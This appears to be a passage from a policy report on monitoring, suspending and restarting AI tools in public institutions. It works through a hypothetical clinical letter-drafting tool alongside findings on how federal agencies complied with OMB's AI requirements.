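Agencies sometimes test their tools but keep no evidence of it. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the tax inspector general examined five AI uses at the IRS and found testing documents for only one. Staff said they had checked the data in every case. They may have, but without documents nobody can repeat a test after an update and compare the results. Five cases are too few to show how common the problem is across the agency.

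*Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the same inspector general could not tell whether the agency's chatbots were helping taxpayers because the performance data were unreliable.

A baseline should include the old way of working as well as the new tool. OMB asks agencies to compare a tool's expected benefit with their existing process. Suppose the invented group checks 800 old letters that clinicians dictated and signed, and finds material errors in four, or 0.5%. The estimated rate for letters that the tool drafts and clinicians sign is about 0.6%, based on the outside assessor's figures. Four errors are too few for a precise comparison, but the two methods seem about equally accurate, so the case for the tool rests on the time it saves.

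The dictation figure is also the only way to know whether suspending the tool would make patients safer.

### From alarm to suspension

Suppose the letter tool's provider replaces its speech recognition without telling anyone, and the error rate rises from 1% to 4%. The group's reader, who checks 40 drafts a day, starts finding one or two errors a day instead of two a week. On the ninth working day, the month's count reaches the alarm threshold of 13. The group can act then rather than at the end of the month without causing extra false alarms, because the count can't go back down.

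At this stage the monitoring plan requires a pause only in the worst-affected clinics, because the alarm may be false and stopping the tool everywhere would add a lot to clinicians' work. If dictation takes five minutes longer per letter, they would spend an extra 83 hours a day on letters.

The group therefore needs a quick second test for triage, which Sidhu and colleagues define as telling real incidents from false alarms and deciding how urgently to respond. On the tenth day, five clinicians spend about seven hours each checking 200 of the latest drafts. If they find six or more errors, the plan is to suspend the tool everywhere. If the error rate were still 1%, they would find that many in only about one test in 60. At 4%, they would find that many in about four tests out of five.

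They find nine, and the safety officer stops the tool at 17:00. From the next morning, dictation should reduce the bad letters sent from about 24 a day to five.

The rule can also leave a tool in use after its error rate has risen. If the rate had only doubled, to 2%, the second test would lead to a full suspension about one time in five. Otherwise, the tool would stay in use in most clinics, under a warning, while staff looked for the cause. Someone senior should accept this risk in writing, because it means choosing how many bad letters to tolerate to save clinicians' time. Some errors, such as a missing penicillin allergy, should prompt action without waiting for a count.

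Suspending the tool does not correct letters that have already gone out. In ten working days, the tool drafted 10,000 letters. About 400 contained an error, and clinicians signed about 240 of those without correcting them. An automated grader as accurate as the Mayo Clinic's would flag about 880 of the drafts, including 360 of the 400 with errors. Staff could read the 880 flagged drafts in about 146 hours and correct the letters that needed it.

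### The test for restarting

The investigators compare the recordings with the transcripts and find that the new speech recognition drops short words when two people talk at once. The provider supplies a correction. Clinicians are still dictating, but their consultations are also being recorded, so the corrected tool can draft letters from the recordings without anyone sending them.

The group sets two conditions for a restart. The tool must not repeat its error on any of the 22 recordings that revealed the fault, and a sample of 800 new drafts must contain no more than nine material errors.

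The limit for restarting the tool is nine errors, lower than the 13 needed to trigger the monthly alarm, because a suspended tool should no longer be presumed to work. The alarm is set on the presumption that the tool is working, so triggering it takes strong evidence of a fault. After a suspension, the group needs evidence that the tool works before restarting it. If the error rate were still 2%, a sample of 800 would contain 12 errors or fewer about one time in five, so restarting whenever the count was below 13 would often return a faulty tool to use. With a limit of nine, this would happen only about one time in 25.

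Under the stricter limit, a properly repaired tool will fail the test more than a quarter of the time. The group should therefore decide before the first test how large any second sample will be and how many errors it will allow across both samples combined. If it kept drawing new samples until one passed, even a faulty tool would pass eventually.

The medical director, rather than the safety officer, approves the restart. This lets one person stop the tool quickly but requires two people and a test to restart it.

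### Changes, outside review and retirement

OMB's definition of a "significant modification" includes any change to the tool, or to how people use it, that makes earlier tests or training misleading. By that standard, the invented group would have to test a new letter template, or the tool's extension to a children's clinic, as carefully as a new model. A test of the finished letters would have caught the fault in the earlier allergy incident.

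Change control works only for changes the group knows about. To catch silent updates like the one to the speech recognition, the group's computers could run the same 50 recordings through the tool every night and alert the safety officer to unusual differences between the drafts. Language models vary their wording even without an update, so the comparison should concentrate on drugs, doses, allergies and negatives.

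OMB requires someone within the agency to review each impact assessment. The official who accepts the risk then receives the reviewer's comments and has to sign. The signature makes it harder for the official to claim later that nobody told them about a problem, but the official and the reviewer may have the same boss.

An institution has to keep a tool's records after it stops using the tool, since some errors come to light only years later. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that some AI records are "intermediary", and that agencies may destroy them once they have created the next record. An agency could take this to cover a letter drafted by the tool, and delete the draft as soon as an official signs the final version. Nobody could then tell whether the tool or the official had made a mistake. The rule doesn't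 require agencies to destroy these records, so the agency should keep the draft for as long as someone might need to investigate the letter.

When an institution retires an AI tool, it can also record what went wrong so that it can use those lessons in its next purchase. GAO reviewed how selected federal agencies buy AI and found that they were not yet doing this systematically.

### Hours for the letter tool

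The group's reading time depends mainly on the monthly sample. The estimate below assumes that one person needs ten minutes to compare a draft with its recording, and that there are three new versions, two alarms and one suspension a year.

| Task | Drafts read in a year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly samples of 800 | 9,600 | 1,600 |
| Tests of three new versions | 2,400 | 400 |
| Second samples after two alarms | 400 | 67 |
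| One restart test | 800 | 133 |
| Assessor's annual sample | 200 | 33 |
| **Total** | **13,400** | **2,233** |

This is the work of about one and a half people, or 34 seconds for each of the 240,000 letters the tool drafts in a year. If the tool saves clinicians five minutes a letter, it saves them 20,000 hours a year, and the reading takes 11% of that. If two people read every draft, it would take 22%. The estimate leaves out time spent investigating incidents and dictating letters during a suspension.

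### A meeting-summary tool and a benefits tool

Few tools need this much checking. The next table compares two hypothetical tools at a public agency. One summarises internal staff meetings, and the other recommends whether people should keep receiving a benefit.

| | Meeting summaries | Benefits recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk grade | Low | High, and on OMB's list |
| Owner | Office manager | Director of benefits |
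| Baseline test | People who were at 20 meetings check the summaries | Caseworkers decide 800 old cases again without seeing the tool's answer |
| Monitoring | 20 summaries a quarter, 15 minutes each | 400 refusals and 400 approvals a month, 45 minutes each |
| Hours of monitoring a year | 20 | 7,200 |
| Suspension | Anyone can stop using it; someone takes notes | A named official stops it; caseworkers decide the cases |
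| Remedy for a mistake | A colleague corrects the summary | Human review and an appeal |

The benefits tool needs a separate sample of refusals because they do the most damage and may be rare. If the tool recommended refusal in 5% of cases, a random sample of 800 cases would contain only about 40 refusals.

Both tools go through the same 13 steps, but for the meeting tool most of them fit on one page. The owner of the meeting tool mainly has to notice when its use changes. If a manager starts using it for disciplinary hearings, a missing "not" could lead to someone losing their job, so the agency should grade that use separately.

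### What federal agencies had done by the deadline

The most complete picture so far of how institutions carry out such a process comes from the April 2026 deadline, which FedScoop asked 28 agencies about. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. These cases suggest that agencies can change what they do when they must stop non-compliant uses by a deadline, though they might have dropped some of the tools anyway.

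At other agencies, the forms did not match the practice. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the monitoring was unfinished and nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published an update. The IRS later promised to complete its impact assessments by November, seven months after the deadline.

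Responsibility is often unclear too. The IRS has added the Treasury's plan for following the memorandum to its own manual, but GAO found that none of the bodies overseeing individual AI uses was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency. The Defense Department had 378 uses of AI, and GAO's October 2026 report on the department, *Artificial Intelligence*, recommended that it define roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule for the forum that resolves problems with responsible AI.

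Agencies can also lawfully avoid the requirements. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a minimum practice that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, but must review the waiver every year and report it to OMB. Few agencies had used waivers by April.

Homeland Security has since gone further. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a directive that took effect in September lets the chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its ban on improper mass surveillance. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to the minimum practices. Those conditions may not protect the surveillance ban, because it is the department's own rule. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology,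 a civil liberties group, objected that such a waiver needs no independent review and never expires.

### Which steps the four views share

Supporters of all four views can accept most of the process, including an inventory, a named owner, a baseline, a monthly sample, an incident log and a fallback. A hospital checking its own tools, an authority looking for a shared fault, an assessor testing a claim and an insurer setting a premium all need to know which version was in use, what it was for, how often it was wrong and who could stop it.

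They part over the steps that involve judging the institution:

- **Risk grading.** Supporters of local monitoring trust the hospital to grade its own tools. Those who favour public authorities or outside assessors can point to the SBA's fraud pilot as a reason to let someone else overrule it.
- **Thresholds.** The Royal College of Radiologists lets each department choose its own. An insurer comparing 40 hospitals would prefer a common one.
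- **Incident response.** A hospital may want to keep its log confidential so that staff speak freely, while an authority needs at least the serious cases.
- **Independent review.** OMB accepts a colleague from the same agency, but many supporters of outside assessment would not.

There is little evidence that any of the steps reduces harm from AI tools, and no controlled trial appears to have tested the whole process. Monitoring combined with a change in practice has the strongest evidence, mainly from anaesthesia, where other improvements may also have helped. The surgical infection trial suggests that an alarm alone may achieve little. Auditors have counted the documents produced for inventories, risk grades and named owners, but they have not counted errors.

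Researchers could learn more from the federal deadline, because many agencies had to adopt the same practices at about the same time and some were late. They could compare error rates in similar tools before and after each agency complied, but would have to allow for the likelihood that well-run agencies complied first. They would also need reliable error rates from before the deadline, which the IRS could not have supplied for its chatbots.
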